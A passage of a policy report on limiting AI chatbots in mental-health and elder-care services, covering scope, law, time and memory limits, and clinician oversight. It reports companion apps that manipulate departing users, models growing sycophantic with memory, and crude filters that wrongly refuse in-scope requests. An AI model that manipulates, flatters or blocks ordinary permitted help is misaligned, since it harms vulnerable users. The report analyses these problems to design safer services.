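The provider of the hypothetical 12-week service for 1,000 adults could apply this advice by writing the following statement. The thresholds are illustrative, and the provider's clinicians would have to set the actual ones.

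| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Reduce symptoms of mild or moderate depression through a fixed course of exercises |
| Admitted | Adults aged 22 or over with a PHQ-9 score of 5 to 14, whom a clinician has assessed in the past two weeks and checked for physical causes and substance use |
| Excluded | People with current suicidal thoughts, psychosis, bipolar disorder, or dependence on alcohol or drugs; the clinician refers them elsewhere |
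| The system may | Teach and practise the exercises, keep a mood and sleep diary, give the PHQ-9 every two weeks, explain course material, and help users prepare questions for a clinician |
| Only a human may | Diagnose, advise on medication, judge the risk of suicide, change the treatment plan, or admit, extend or discharge a user |
| Duration | 12 weeks, with a weekly reminder of the purpose and end date and a clinician's review in week 6; one four-week extension after a new assessment |
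| If symptoms worsen | A clinician calls by the next working day after a rise of 5 points on the PHQ-9 or any score of 15 or more; suicidal statements go straight to the crisis procedure |
| Requests outside the scope | The system explains the limit, offers help it may give, and names a human who can deal with the rest; staff review these requests every week |

An upper limit of 14 admits people with moderate depression, who worried the committee more. The service can justify this because a clinician assesses everyone and stays involved. If the provider dropped the assessment to save money, the limit should fall to 9 or lower. The age limit turns away people aged 18 to 21, and the clinic would have to offer them something else.

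The entry criteria should not automatically remove people already using the service. A woman who scores 12 at admission and 16 in week 4 would no longer qualify, but removing her would take away support just as she got worse. Under this statement, a clinician calls her the next working day, and she keeps access to the exercises until they decide together what to do.

The other two invented services need shorter statements. The algebra tutor may explain and set problems from the year's syllabus, while the teacher handles grades and anything about a pupil's home life. The home companion may chat, play the radio and repeat the tablet schedule the daughter entered. It may not tell her mother whether to take a missed tablet or decide whether a new pain matters, so it needs the phone number of someone who can.

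### The line between a wellness product and a medical device

Scope also affects which rules apply. In the United States, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease or other condition. Software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease is not a medical device. The FDA also chooses not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk devices, a policy called enforcement discretion. The FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) gives the example of software that offers a "skill of the day" to psychiatric patients when their anxiety rises.

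The FDA can infer a company's intention from its claims, its product's design or how it distributes the product, so a disclaimer may not be enough to establish that intention. The *Los Angeles Times* article "As AI 'therapists' dish out advice" (2026) describes a chatbot character called "Psychologist" that reassures anxious users and gives them advice. Small print tells users to treat everything it says as fiction.

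Scope drift can turn a wellness product into a medical one, even without any change to its code. For example, the maker of an app that teaches breathing exercises for everyday stress might begin to advertise it as a treatment for panic disorder, which is a medical claim. A later update might let the chatbot interpret users' symptoms and tell them whether they have the disorder, which is diagnosis. The maker and people who downloaded the app before either change may still think of it as a wellness app.

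Speakers at the FDA meeting disagreed about whether this distinction works. Derrick Hull, a psychologist at Slingshot AI, argued that wellness chatbots such as his company's Ash can remain low risk under existing rules, and said Ash repeatedly tells users that it cannot diagnose. Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, replied in effect that the categories overlap because a vulnerable user can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. Ash's reminders may correct a misunderstanding, but they don't help someone whose condition has changed. So even a wellness service needs a plan for users who get worse.

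#### What the FDA has done since

On 18 August 2026, the FDA issued a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices of all kinds. Its announcement, FDA (2026), outlines a possible framework that rates risk on two axes, which Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* identifies as the device's autonomy and the potential harm from a wrong output. The FDA also proposed assessing a device's competence in a way loosely modelled on the training and evaluation of doctors. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* adds that such tests might examine whether a device stays within its stated purpose.

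The FDA acknowledged that generative AI makes a product's intended use harder to limit. It is considering how to assess conversations that move from giving information to telling a patient what to do, and whether adding "talk to your doctor" makes a reply less directive.

The paper is neither guidance nor policy, as the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* stresses. The FDA accepted comments until 19 October and received hundreds, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). Moen's *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (2026), a page from the app maker Veisund, found no generative AI product for a mental health condition among the 1,614 AI devices on the FDA's list in September. Moen also wrote that the agency had taken no public action since the committee met, but this overlooks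 the August paper.

### State laws and California's veto

American states have meanwhile written their own rules on AI psychotherapy, which National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* compares.

| State | Main rule |
|---|---|
| Nevada | AI providers may not make mental health chatbots available or claim that AI can provide psychotherapy |
| Illinois, Maine, Rhode Island, Vermont | Psychotherapy must come from a qualified professional |
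| Colorado | AI providers may not present AI as a therapist, and a further rule will stop health plans paying for AI psychotherapy |
| Tennessee | AI providers may not present AI as a therapist |
| Utah | Mental health chatbots are legal if they disclose that they are AI |
| California | A new law, AB 1979, will stop health facilities, with limited exceptions, from using AI to perform a licensed professional's functions independently |

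Tennessee's rule concerns what a company claims, so a company might comply by dropping the word "therapist" and leaving the product unchanged. Nevada's rule prevents this, but it could also bar a chatbot that had done well in trials. A provider of the 12-week depression service would need legal advice on whether its clinicians are involved enough to comply with the law in each state where it operates.

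California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed stricter rules on 30 September 2026. Senate Bill 903, by the Democratic senator Steve Padilla, would have banned companies from advertising or offering AI chatbots as psychotherapy. It would also have required licensed professionals to review therapeutic decisions made with AI, and health providers to get patients' permission to record therapy sessions or triage mental health care with it.

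Professional associations of psychologists, therapists and counsellors supported it, as did the National Union of Healthcare Workers. They argued that chatbots can give inaccurate information or mishandle a crisis, and that vulnerable people may mistake them for qualified professionals. Padilla and other supporters also wanted to protect licensed workers from being replaced, an argument that would apply even if the chatbots worked well.

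Opponents said the bill would slow access to care. Robert Boykin of TechNet, which represents technology companies, told the Los Angeles Times that it "puts a clinician bottleneck in front of the intake and screening tools" that help patients get care sooner. He pointed out that every California county is short of behavioural health workers. Supporters cited the same shortage. The EIN Presswire press release *California State Senate Approves Legislation to Protect Against Dangerous AI Therapy Products* notes that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few providers and that many people have turned to chatbots.

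The two sides were partly arguing about different uses of AI. Opponents objected mostly to the rules for clinics, where reviewing routine steps takes up clinicians' time. Many of the supporters' concerns were about chatbots that people use with no clinician present. A narrower bill could restrict unsupervised AI therapy and still let clinics automate intake forms.

Newsom considered SB 903 too broad, but he praised its goals and invited a narrower version, according to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026). Earlier that month, he had signed SB 1119, a separate law on companion chatbots, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). Federal law could still override such state rules. In March 2026, the White House urged broad preemption of state AI regulation, according to the National Law Review's *Today's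 Goldilocks Problem* (2026).

### How a general-purpose model drifts

A conventional medication reminder does only what it was programmed to do, but one built on a large language model can also give advice on marriage, tax or surgery, because its training text covers those subjects. Providers usually limit its scope through written instructions that accompany every conversation, and sometimes add a second program that screens requests and replies. These measures make out-of-scope answers less likely but do not rule them out.

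Drift often happens in small steps. Suppose a user of the depression service says in week 2 that she sleeps badly, and the system helps her keep a sleep diary. In week 3 she asks whether her antidepressant could be the cause, and it describes common side effects. In week 4 she asks whether to take half a tablet. Each new question follows naturally from the last and, because the system remembers its earlier answers, looks like part of the same task.

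The question about side effects is the hard case, because general information isn't quite medical advice, but a tired user may take it as a reason to change her dose. The scope statement should settle such cases in advance, for example by allowing the system to show only text from the medicine's leaflet. Testers also need to follow the whole conversation, since testing only the first request would not reveal the problem.

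Providers also cause drift. The company that supplies the underlying model may update it, so the same instructions produce different behaviour. A clinician with a long waiting list may refer people who score 18 because the chatbot is the only help available that week. To catch these changes, the provider can make one named person responsible for approving any scope change and have staff check monthly who is using the service and for what.

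### Answering requests outside the scope

Clarkson suggested that a program might refuse to work when a conversation went beyond what it could handle. Refusal prevents some bad answers but can leave the user with no help. A crude filter might react to the word "died" in "my mother died in March", although grief is an ordinary subject in a depression service. If the system then lists hotlines and ends the conversation, the user doesn't get the support they came for.

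Stricter refusal isn't automatically safer, because it can also turn away more people whose requests are within the scope. Suppose the 1,000 users each have four conversations a week for 12 weeks, or 48,000 in all, and 2% of these (960) include a request outside the scope. A filter that catches 95% of the 960 misses 48. If it also wrongly refuses 1% of the other 47,040 conversations, that makes about 470 wrong refusals. A stricter filter might catch 99% and miss about 10, but wrongly refuse 3%, or about 1,411. It would catch about 38 more out-of-scope requests and wrongly refuse about 940 more conversations.

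A strict filter may be worthwhile for questions about changing a dose, where one bad answer can do serious harm, but probably not for questions about a difficult boss. A provider can set a strict filter for medication and a looser one for everyday problems.

When the system has to decline, the user needs to know what to do next. Chevon Rariy, a physician on the committee, made this point about a device that could not reach a diagnosis, asking, "And then what?" The system might tell the user who wants to halve her tablet: "I can't advise you on changing your dose. Please speak to someone before you change it, because stopping suddenly can make you feel unwell. A pharmacist can help today, or I can send your question to Maria, the clinic nurse, who replies by five o'clock. We can also look at your sleep diary while you wait."

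This reply explains the limit, gives the safety information that cannot wait, and offers a named person, a time and something useful to do meanwhile. Clinicians should write the safety sentence in advance, because the model might get it wrong. The system should offer Maria's help only when she is on duty, and send her the question only if the user agrees. Just saying "talk to your doctor" leaves the user to arrange everything alone, and is of little use to someone who has no doctor or can't pay for a visit.

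Requests outside the scope can also reveal a need that the provider missed. If in one month 60 of the 1,000 users ask about cutting down on alcohol, the provider could arrange referrals to an alcohol service or develop and test a new part of the course. In either case, the person responsible should change the scope statement before anyone changes the system.

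## Limiting time, memory and the system's manner

A service that stays within its scope can still take up a user's evenings, store everything they confide and plead with them to stay. Limits on time, memory and manner address these problems. Providers can choose most of these limits themselves, though New York, California and China now prescribe some, mostly for children.

### Time

A provider can cap the length of a session or total daily use, close the service during quiet hours, or show reminders to take a break. Legislators first chose reminders, which are the mildest of these measures because users can dismiss them and carry on.

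New York's Article 47, reproduced in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), requires operators of AI companions to tell users of any age that they are not communicating with a human. Operators must do this at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues, but they need not give the opening notice more than once a day. California's SB 243, in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), also sets a three-hour interval, but only for users the operator knows are minors. Its notice must remind them that the chatbot is not human and encourage them to take a break.

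Suppose someone has ten 30-minute conversations in a day, with an hour between them. They total five hours, but a timer that restarts with each conversation never passes 30 minutes. With that timer, an adult in New York would see the notice once, at the start of the day, and a teenager in California would get no break reminder. A timer that added up the whole day would reach two hours at the end of the fourth conversation and three hours at the end of the sixth.

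The result also depends on how long the gaps are, because neither statute defines when an interaction stops "continuing". With gaps of only ten minutes, the same ten conversations would span six and a half hours, and a provider could reasonably treat them as one interaction and show the reminder twice. If the provider treats them as separate, someone who chats for 35 hours a week may not get a reminder, even though someone who chats for three and a half hours once a month does.

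California has since adopted time caps for children. SB 1119, or Adam's Law, is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. According to the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI, which his parents are suing, publicly supported the bill. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), from 1 July 2027 a child's session will end after one hour and the day's use after two, unless a parent changes these default settings. The daily cap would stop the person with ten short conversations after the fourth, though the one-hour cap would never affect them.

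A child can still get more than two hours by switching companies, because the total covers only chatbots that one operator controls. Some adults will face the same caps, because an operator that does not determine its users' ages must apply the children's protections to everyone. It may lift the defaults only for people it knows are adults.

The change of law also seems to leave six months in which California requires no break reminder for children, although operators can keep sending one. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's three-hour reminder for minors. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the duties that replace the old ones don't start until July.

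#### Choosing the numbers

The trials don't establish a safe number of minutes, so a practical starting point is the time the task needs. In the 12-week depression service, four 20-minute conversations a week add up to 16 hours in total. A patient who talks to the system for five hours a day would reach that total in just over three days, and is probably using the system for something other than the course.

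The provider might set a soft limit of 40 minutes a day, enough for two sessions on a bad day. When a patient reaches it, the system would finish the current exercise, save the patient's place and suggest stopping, but the patient could continue. The system could also notify staff when a patient's weekly total passes 300 minutes, almost four times the planned amount. If 20 of the 1,000 patients passed that total in a week and staff spent 15 minutes calling each one, the calls would take five hours. A provider that can't spare those five hours should not set up the notification.

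Hard caps suit children and narrow tasks better. The algebra tutor could stop after 30 minutes on a school night, and the teacher could extend this before an exam. For the 82-year-old with the home companion, a cap should apply only to chatting, so that the radio and the tablet reminder keep working after she reaches it.

Quiet hours are harder to judge. Closing a service from midnight to six protects sleep and removes the temptation to settle an argument with a chatbot overnight, but some people turn to a chatbot then because nobody else is awake. The depression service could close its open conversation at night and leave a short sleep exercise available. No cap or quiet period should block access to crisis help.

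### Memory

A language model does not normally learn anything about a user from a conversation. The software around it saves transcripts or short notes, then inserts some of them into the instructions for the next conversation. A provider can therefore limit what the software stores, how long it stores it, or which stored items it passes to the model. These limits are separate, so hiding old conversations from the model does not delete them from the provider's servers.

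Continuity often requires less memory than people expect. The algebra tutor needs to remember that a pupil keeps losing the minus sign when expanding brackets, but not that his parents are separating. The depression service needs the patient's goal, the exercise she has reached and her recent scores. A home companion that has forgotten yesterday's conversation about its user's sore hip will seem rude, but it could ask "How are you today?" and let her bring up the hip.

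#### What a long memory can do

A long memory makes a chatbot seem more like a friend and also creates a privacy risk, in the home as well as on a server. If a talking device asks an elderly woman about her bladder infection while a neighbour is visiting, it discloses a medical fact without any breach of security.

Stored notes can preserve mistakes too. Suppose a patient says she has thought about stopping her antidepressant, and the system notes that she has stopped. Every later conversation starts from the false note, and she may never find out why the advice seems odd. If each conversation independently has a 2% chance of adding such an error, the chance that her record contains at least one after 48 conversations is 1 − 0.98⁴⁸, or about 62%. If each note expires after two weeks, the record holds notes from only the last eight conversations, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.98⁸, or about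 15%. The 2% is invented, but the difference would be large at any plausible low rate.

Memory may also make a system more agreeable. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, gave several language models two weeks of real conversation history from 38 people. The models tended to agree with users more with this context, and a stored user profile produced the largest increases. The effect varied between models, and newer ones may behave differently. The finding is still a reason to test a service with a full memory, since a test on a blank account could miss the problem.

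#### Middle courses

A goal-only record contains what the user is working towards, what they have done and what comes next. For a patient trying to see more people, it might read: "Goal: phone one friend a week. Done in weeks 1, 2 and 4. Next exercise: planning a visit." It omits who the friend is and why they fell out. The patient may have to explain that again, which some people will find tiresome and others will prefer.

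Expiry dates let a system keep more information for a limited time. An analysis by the California State Assembly, apparently of an earlier version of SB 1119, describes an "ephemeral mode" that permanently deletes conversations within 48 hours. The enacted law instead requires operators to turn off memory between conversations by default for children. The rules loosen at 16. The service may then store old conversations for the teenager to reopen, provided it does not use them to build a lasting profile. It may also turn memory on by default if the operator has effective safeguards, such as controls that stop the chatbot from returning to topics identified as risky.

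Users can also correct the system's memory if they can read and edit it, but many will never open the settings page. The system can check important notes with them at the start of a session, for example by saying, "Last time you planned to ring your brother on Sunday. Is that right?" Answering takes a few seconds and lets the user object before the note affects anything.

The depression service could combine these approaches as follows. The periods are illustrative.

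| Record | How long the system uses it | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal, current exercise, next review | Until discharge | Patient and clinician |
| Mood and sleep diary, PHQ-9 scores | Until discharge, then in the clinic's record only | Patient can add a correction; clinician can amend |
| Summary of each conversation | 14 days | Patient can edit or delete |
| Details about other people | Until the conversation ends | Patient can delete sooner |
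| Statements about suicide or self-harm | As long as the clinic's safety procedure requires | Clinician, with the patient's correction attached |

The last row shows why deleting everything can't be a universal rule. If an operator has notified a parent of a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, SB 1119 itself requires the operator to keep the relevant conversation for at least three years. Patients should hear about such exceptions before they start, because breaking a promise to delete everything will damage trust more than being honest about the limits.

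### New York's ban on using earlier disclosures

New York's Article 48 is much stricter than any of these intermediate approaches. Its text, in New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), bars operators from offering minors any feature that uses information about the user's health, well-being or personal matters that the system acquired from the user more than 12 hours earlier "or in any previous user session". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026).

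Because of the second condition, the 12-hour limit matters only within a single very long session. A disclosure from an hour ago is off limits if the teenager has since started a new session. The law does not define a session, so a provider can't be sure whether a pupil who closes her laptop at lunchtime and opens it again at three has started another.

In a version of the depression service for 16-year-olds, a girl might say on Monday that she has been skipping lunch since she changed schools. On Thursday the system wouldn't be allowed to use this, so it couldn't ask whether she had eaten that day, notice that the problem had lasted three weeks, or compare her mood with last week's. If she mentioned suicidal thoughts on Monday, the system would have to reply on Tuesday as though she hadn't. California's law avoids this by excluding information needed for a child's safety from its definition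 of memory, but New York's ban has no such exception.

Article 48 also bars the chatbot from asking unprompted questions about a minor's emotions, which would seem to rule out a fortnightly depression questionnaire. It may not imply that it has a professional relationship with the user. The law exempts customer service, internal business tools and some systems for efficiency, research or technical assistance, but not healthcare or education. The Legal 500 advises health providers, including those that treat children, to check every chatbot they offer before January.

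The ban is easier to defend for a chatbot that a 14-year-old uses for company. The company behind an entertainment product has no clinical need to store what a child confided months ago, and it has a strong incentive to use it if that keeps the child talking. The problem is the broad definition, which covers any generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" through text or speech. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* made this objection to an earlier version, contrasting it with Article 47's definition of an AI companion. The council represents businesses that would have to comply, but its objection is reasonable, and the enacted law kept the wording it criticised.

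A supervised service may still be able to carry some information from one conversation to the next. The ban concerns information acquired "from the user", so a treatment goal that a clinician enters might fall outside it. A clinician might also be able to read the earlier conversations and raise the subject herself. The algebra tutor could probably remember that a pupil confuses factors with multiples, which is hardly a personal matter, but perhaps not that he panics in tests. These are possible readings of an untested law, and a provider would need legal advice before relying on them. An exemption for services supervised by a clinician or teacher would remove most of the conflict.

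The rules also affect services for adults, because an operator in New York must use an approved or reasonable method to establish that a user is not a minor before offering any of the restricted features. The operator can't just accept the user's word that they are an adult.

### Manner

Manner covers how the system speaks about itself and the user. Kirk's trial suggests that a provider can remove the system's claims to have feelings without making the service less useful. For example, the system can say "Welcome back" instead of "I missed you", and "You've phoned someone three weeks in a row" instead of "I'm so proud of you".

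Limiting flattery takes more judgement because encouragement is part of teaching and therapy. A pupil learns nothing from "You're a maths genius", but can use "You checked the signs this time, and that's why it worked" on the next problem. SB 1119 allows for this difference by restricting only praise that is excessive and disproportionate to the context. Article 48 bans flattery and sycophancy towards minors outright. The bill as introduced, New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), restricted flattery only where the chatbot put it before the user's safety. It would also have stopped chatbots from calling themselves "I" or "me", but legislators dropped that rule. The rule would have forced a tutor to write clumsy sentences such as "this system cannot see the diagram", and it is not obvious that it would have made anyone safer.

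An uncertain manner can also help. For a study described below, Meng, Chen and colleagues interviewed a man with mild cognitive impairment who had asked a health chatbot whether his dizziness was serious. It told him that there were many possible causes and that he should contact a doctor, and he trusted it more because it didn't give a definite answer.

#### Saying goodbye

A user who says goodbye clearly wants to stop, so anything the system does to delay them is easy to recognise. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps and found that roughly two in five received a manipulative reply. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving. Others hinted at something the user was about to miss, ignored the goodbye, or described physically holding the user back. One app, designed for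 wellness, produced no such replies, so companies can evidently avoid them.

In experiments with 3,300 US adults, these manipulative replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times compared with neutral replies. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. They also felt more manipulated and were more inclined to abandon the app. A company that measured only minutes of use would count this as a success, even if many of the extra messages came from annoyed people repeating that they had to go.

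The 14-fold figure is the largest effect, and it presumably starts from a low base, because most people have little to add after an ordinary goodbye. The experiments covered only the minutes after a farewell, so they can't establish whether months of such replies make someone dependent. But a provider doesn't need proof of long-term harm to let people leave when they ask to.

Chinese law requires providers to give users a convenient way to exit, such as a button or spoken command, and to stop promptly without using further conversation to keep them there, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). SB 1119 requires reasonable measures to prevent the system from discouraging a child from taking breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return often.

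In the depression service, a good reply to "I'm off to bed" would be "Good night. Your next exercise will be here on Thursday." The system should say nothing more unless the goodbye suggests danger. If a patient who has been talking about death says "Goodbye, and thank you for everything", the system should start the crisis procedure, and a designer should make sure that a rule about short farewells doesn't prevent this.

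#### Reminders that the system is not human

Legislators who require such reminders presumably expect them to correct the mistaken belief that a chatbot is a person. Some users do believe this, especially children or people with dementia. But many adults who grow attached to a chatbot already know that it is software, so the reminder gives them no new information.

Reminding users that they are talking to an AI may change how they feel. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI Can Help People Feel Heard, but an AI Label Diminishes This Impact*, found that AI replies made recipients feel more heard than human replies did, but that recipients felt less heard when they learned a reply came from AI. A reminder could therefore weaken a user's attachment to the system, or it could take comfort away from someone who has little of it. The experiment tested labels on individual replies, not a notice that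 a lonely person sees every day for months.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo (2026) argue in *Reminders That Chatbots Are Not Human Are Risky* that mandatory reminders may distress isolated users, and that people sometimes confide in a chatbot precisely because it isn't human. They base this on related research, not on a trial of the notices that New York and California require. It is not yet clear whether such reminders help or hurt lonely users, and the answer may well differ between someone who is confused and someone who is only sad.

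Providers can reduce the risk within the law. Article 47 requires a notice "at least" every three hours, so a provider can show it early, during a natural pause, instead of interrupting a woman who has just written that nobody else listens to her. The notice can say, "You're talking to an AI program. If you'd like to talk to a person tonight, here is how," which is as truthful as "This is not a human" and more useful. Providers should check whether lonely users leave in distress after seeing the notice.

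#### Personas

A persona is a character that the system plays, with a name and perhaps a voice, history or family role. Some personas are harmless, such as a cartoon owl that explains fractions, which may hold a nine-year-old's attention better than a blank text box. But under Article 48, the owl must not suggest to a minor that it is alive or has human emotions.

Family and romantic roles raise more serious problems because they bring obligations. A grandmother who believes her AI "grandson" is lonely may stay up to keep him company. The home companion would be safer with a plain name and a voice unlike that of anyone she knows. If she asks for her late husband's voice, her daughter should not treat the request as an ordinary change of settings.

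### How the laws compare

China's measures came into force on 15 July 2026, as Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reported. Their rules on the system's manner are broader than those in the American laws because some protect adults as well as children. Providers may not cater excessively to users, induce emotional dependence or damage users' real relationships. Users can copy and delete their chat history. Providers need separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information from that history, unless another law provides otherwise.

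| Law | Who is protected | Time | Memory | Manner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | All users of AI companions | No cap | No limit | Notice at the start and every three hours that the user is not talking to a human |
| New York, Article 48 (from January 2027) | Minors using almost any generative chatbot | No cap | No use of personal disclosures from earlier sessions | No claims of human emotion, flattery, emotional appeals or unprompted questions about feelings |
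| California, SB 243 | Minors, for the rules on time | Break reminder every three hours | No limit | Notice that the chatbot is not human |
| California, SB 1119 (defaults from July 2027) | Children using companion chatbots | One hour a session, two hours a day | Off by default, with looser rules from age 16 | Measures against claims of feeling, romantic interest and excessive praise |
| China's measures | Users of services with ongoing emotional interaction | Reminder after each two hours of continuous use; limits for minors | Users can copy and delete | No induced dependence or emotional manipulation; no virtual relatives or partners for minors |

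The final Chinese rules are narrower than the draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published on 27 December 2025. The draft, reproduced in Huanqiu's *国家互联网信息办公室就《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见* (2025), covered products that simulate a human personality and interact with people emotionally. The final Article 2, translated into Japanese in the law firm City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), applies only where the emotional interaction is continuing. According to Latham & Watkins, the final measures expressly exclude customer service, work assistants and learning services that do not provide such interaction. The algebra tutor would therefore fall outside them unless it began to offer continuing emotional interaction.

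The time rule may have narrowed too. The draft called for a reminder to pause whenever anyone used a service for more than two hours without a break. Latham & Watkins describe the final two-hour reminder as a duty towards users who show signs of excessive dependence or addiction. On that reading, a provider has to recognise dependence before it starts timing a user's session. Showing the reminder to everyone would be simpler and would not require the provider to make that judgement.

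The draft also barred services from simulating an elderly user's relatives. Latham & Watkins list no such ban among the final duties towards elderly people, which concern guidance, warnings and prompt answers to requests for help. Services in China can apparently still simulate relatives for elderly users, but the final rules ban virtual relatives and partners for minors.

Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the measures for using a single standard to identify vulnerable groups and propose taking mental condition into account. This would help a severely depressed man of 40, who is neither a minor nor elderly, but the provider would have to find out that he is depressed, which would reduce his privacy.

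### How people with cognitive impairment judge limits

People who live with such limits do not always share the designers' view of them. In *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 45 people aged 60 or over with cognitive impairment, which was mild in 22, moderate in 12 and severe in 11. They interviewed 31 of them directly and relied on the observations of seven doctors and seven relatives for the other 14. The participants used health question-and-answer tools, memory exercises, health management apps and, in 12 cases, chatbots for emotional companionship.

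Some of these systems capped the length of a conversation, suggested a break or told the user to contact family. A woman with mild impairment explained why someone might want such a limit: "Sometimes I keep talking to it, and I don't want to stop." Another participant was fond of chatting with AI, so his doctor had recommended a special chatbot. He laughed that he was in no danger of addiction because "the robot will actually push me away", and he seemed more amused than hurt. Other participants did not welcome the interruptions, particularly when the chatbot was easier to reach than other people.

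Doctors and relatives were more enthusiastic. One physician wanted the "push-away action" for fear that AI would weaken already fragile relationships. Meng and colleagues note that this fear is not evidence that any relationship had suffered. Sending a user away from a chatbot helps a fragile relationship only if the other person responds.

Almost everyone with mild impairment, and many people with moderate impairment, reported tension between safety and independence across all the protective measures, including restricted answers and requirements for family approval. They complained that the systems took decisions away from them or gave too little practical help. Notices about memory also had drawbacks. One man said he didn't dare to say everything because the system told him it was recording. Such caution may be a sensible response to a real risk, but it could also stop someone from mentioning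 a fall.

Complaints became rarer as impairment grew more severe, which could easily mislead a provider. Meng and colleagues attribute this partly to people losing the ability to notice or resist a restriction, and they avoided inferring users' feelings from caregivers' reports. The study consists of single interviews about many different products, so it can't establish whether conversation limits reduced dependence, but it gives a commissioner reason to distrust a satisfaction survey that only carers have filled in.

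Meng and colleagues recommend limits that change with a person's condition. The woman with the home companion has no diagnosis of cognitive impairment, so she should choose her own limits, with her daughter's help if she wants it. She might want the device to stay silent after ten at night and forget everything except her tablet times and favourite radio stations. If her memory later fails, her daughter and a clinician may need to tighten some settings. They should write down her preferences now, while she can still explain them.

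## Giving clinicians and family carers oversight

A daily cap works without supervision, but a depressed patient can get much worse while staying within it. Someone has to notice, and that person needs time to look and the power to act. There are four main ways to arrange this: a human can approve the system's proposals before they reach the user, read transcripts afterwards, respond to alerts, or meet the user at fixed intervals. The table shows how each might work in the invented 12-week depression service, with illustrative deadlines.

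| Arrangement | What the clinician sees | How fast they must act | What they may change | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval in advance | A draft message or plan, with the conversation behind it | Minutes for a message, a day or two for a plan | Edit, reject or replace the draft | Plausible errors, and anything the patient left out |
| Transcript review | Whole conversations after they end | Within a week | Contact the patient, correct the record, ask for changes to the system | Emergencies, and anything in transcripts that nobody reads |
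| Alerts | The conversation or answer that triggered the alert | Within hours, or at once if danger is immediate | Call the patient, escalate the case, pause the system for that patient | Danger that the software doesn't recognise, and slow change |
| Fixed meetings | The patient, with a summary of recent use | At the meeting | The treatment plan, the limits, or whether support continues | Events between meetings that the patient doesn't mention |

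Only approval in advance can stop a bad message from reaching the patient, while the other arrangements limit how long a problem lasts. In meetings, the clinician can also learn things that the patient never typed, such as that she has lost weight. Meetings also help with patients who stop using the system, because someone who goes silent in week 4 produces no transcripts and triggers no alerts unless the provider has set one up for silence.

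### Approving advice before the patient sees it

Approval works best when few of the system's messages need it. A general practitioner must rate every reply from Mo, a medical chatbot from the telehealth company Alan Health, within 15 minutes, and can edit replies or take over the conversation. This takes a great deal of clinicians' time. A less demanding option is to let the system ask questions freely and require approval only for its advice.

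*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested this option with a version of AMIE, Google's research system for medical conversations. AMIE interviewed each patient under instructions not to give a diagnosis or recommend treatment, and a second program checked its replies for such advice. AMIE then wrote a clinical note and a draft message to the patient. A primary care doctor could read both beside the full transcript, edit them, and either send the message or arrange a follow-up consultation. The doctor could do this later, so nobody had to supervise the conversation live.

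The patients were actors working from 60 written scenarios. Doctors accepted AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 56 of them. Supervising AMIE took doctors about 40% less time than a complete text consultation had in an earlier study. Independent doctors also rated the supervised consultations higher when AMIE did the interview than when nurse practitioners, physician assistants or early-career doctors did it under the same restrictions. However, those clinicians had no training in this unusual way of working, so the comparison is weak evidence of how they perform in ordinary practice.

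The supervising doctors' edits were less successful. They improved the quality of AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 scenarios, made it worse in 13 and left it unchanged in 43. In 26 scenarios, independent raters judged that the doctor had not edited the patient message appropriately. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that the raters and doctors may have had different ideas of what the notes were for, and that the ratings may not have captured some useful edits, such as added safety advice. AMIE's first diagnosis was also usually right, which left little to improve. Even so, a commissioner can't assume that a doctor's sign-off makes the advice better.

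Doctors caught many of AMIE's factual errors. The team's review of the edits found that doctors, who could check the notes against the transcript, consistently corrected invented details. In one case AMIE missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated gallbladder inflammation as less likely. A doctor who read only the note would have had no reason to question this. Checking took considerable effort, partly because AMIE's notes were much longer than the clinicians' own.

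A provider can also send humans only the questions the system can't answer. Vedadi and colleagues describe ASHABot, a WhatsApp chatbot for community health workers in India that passes such questions to nurse-midwives, who vote on an answer. This saves a lot of time, but it fails whenever the system gives a confident wrong answer, because no human receives the question.

#### Plans that change over several visits

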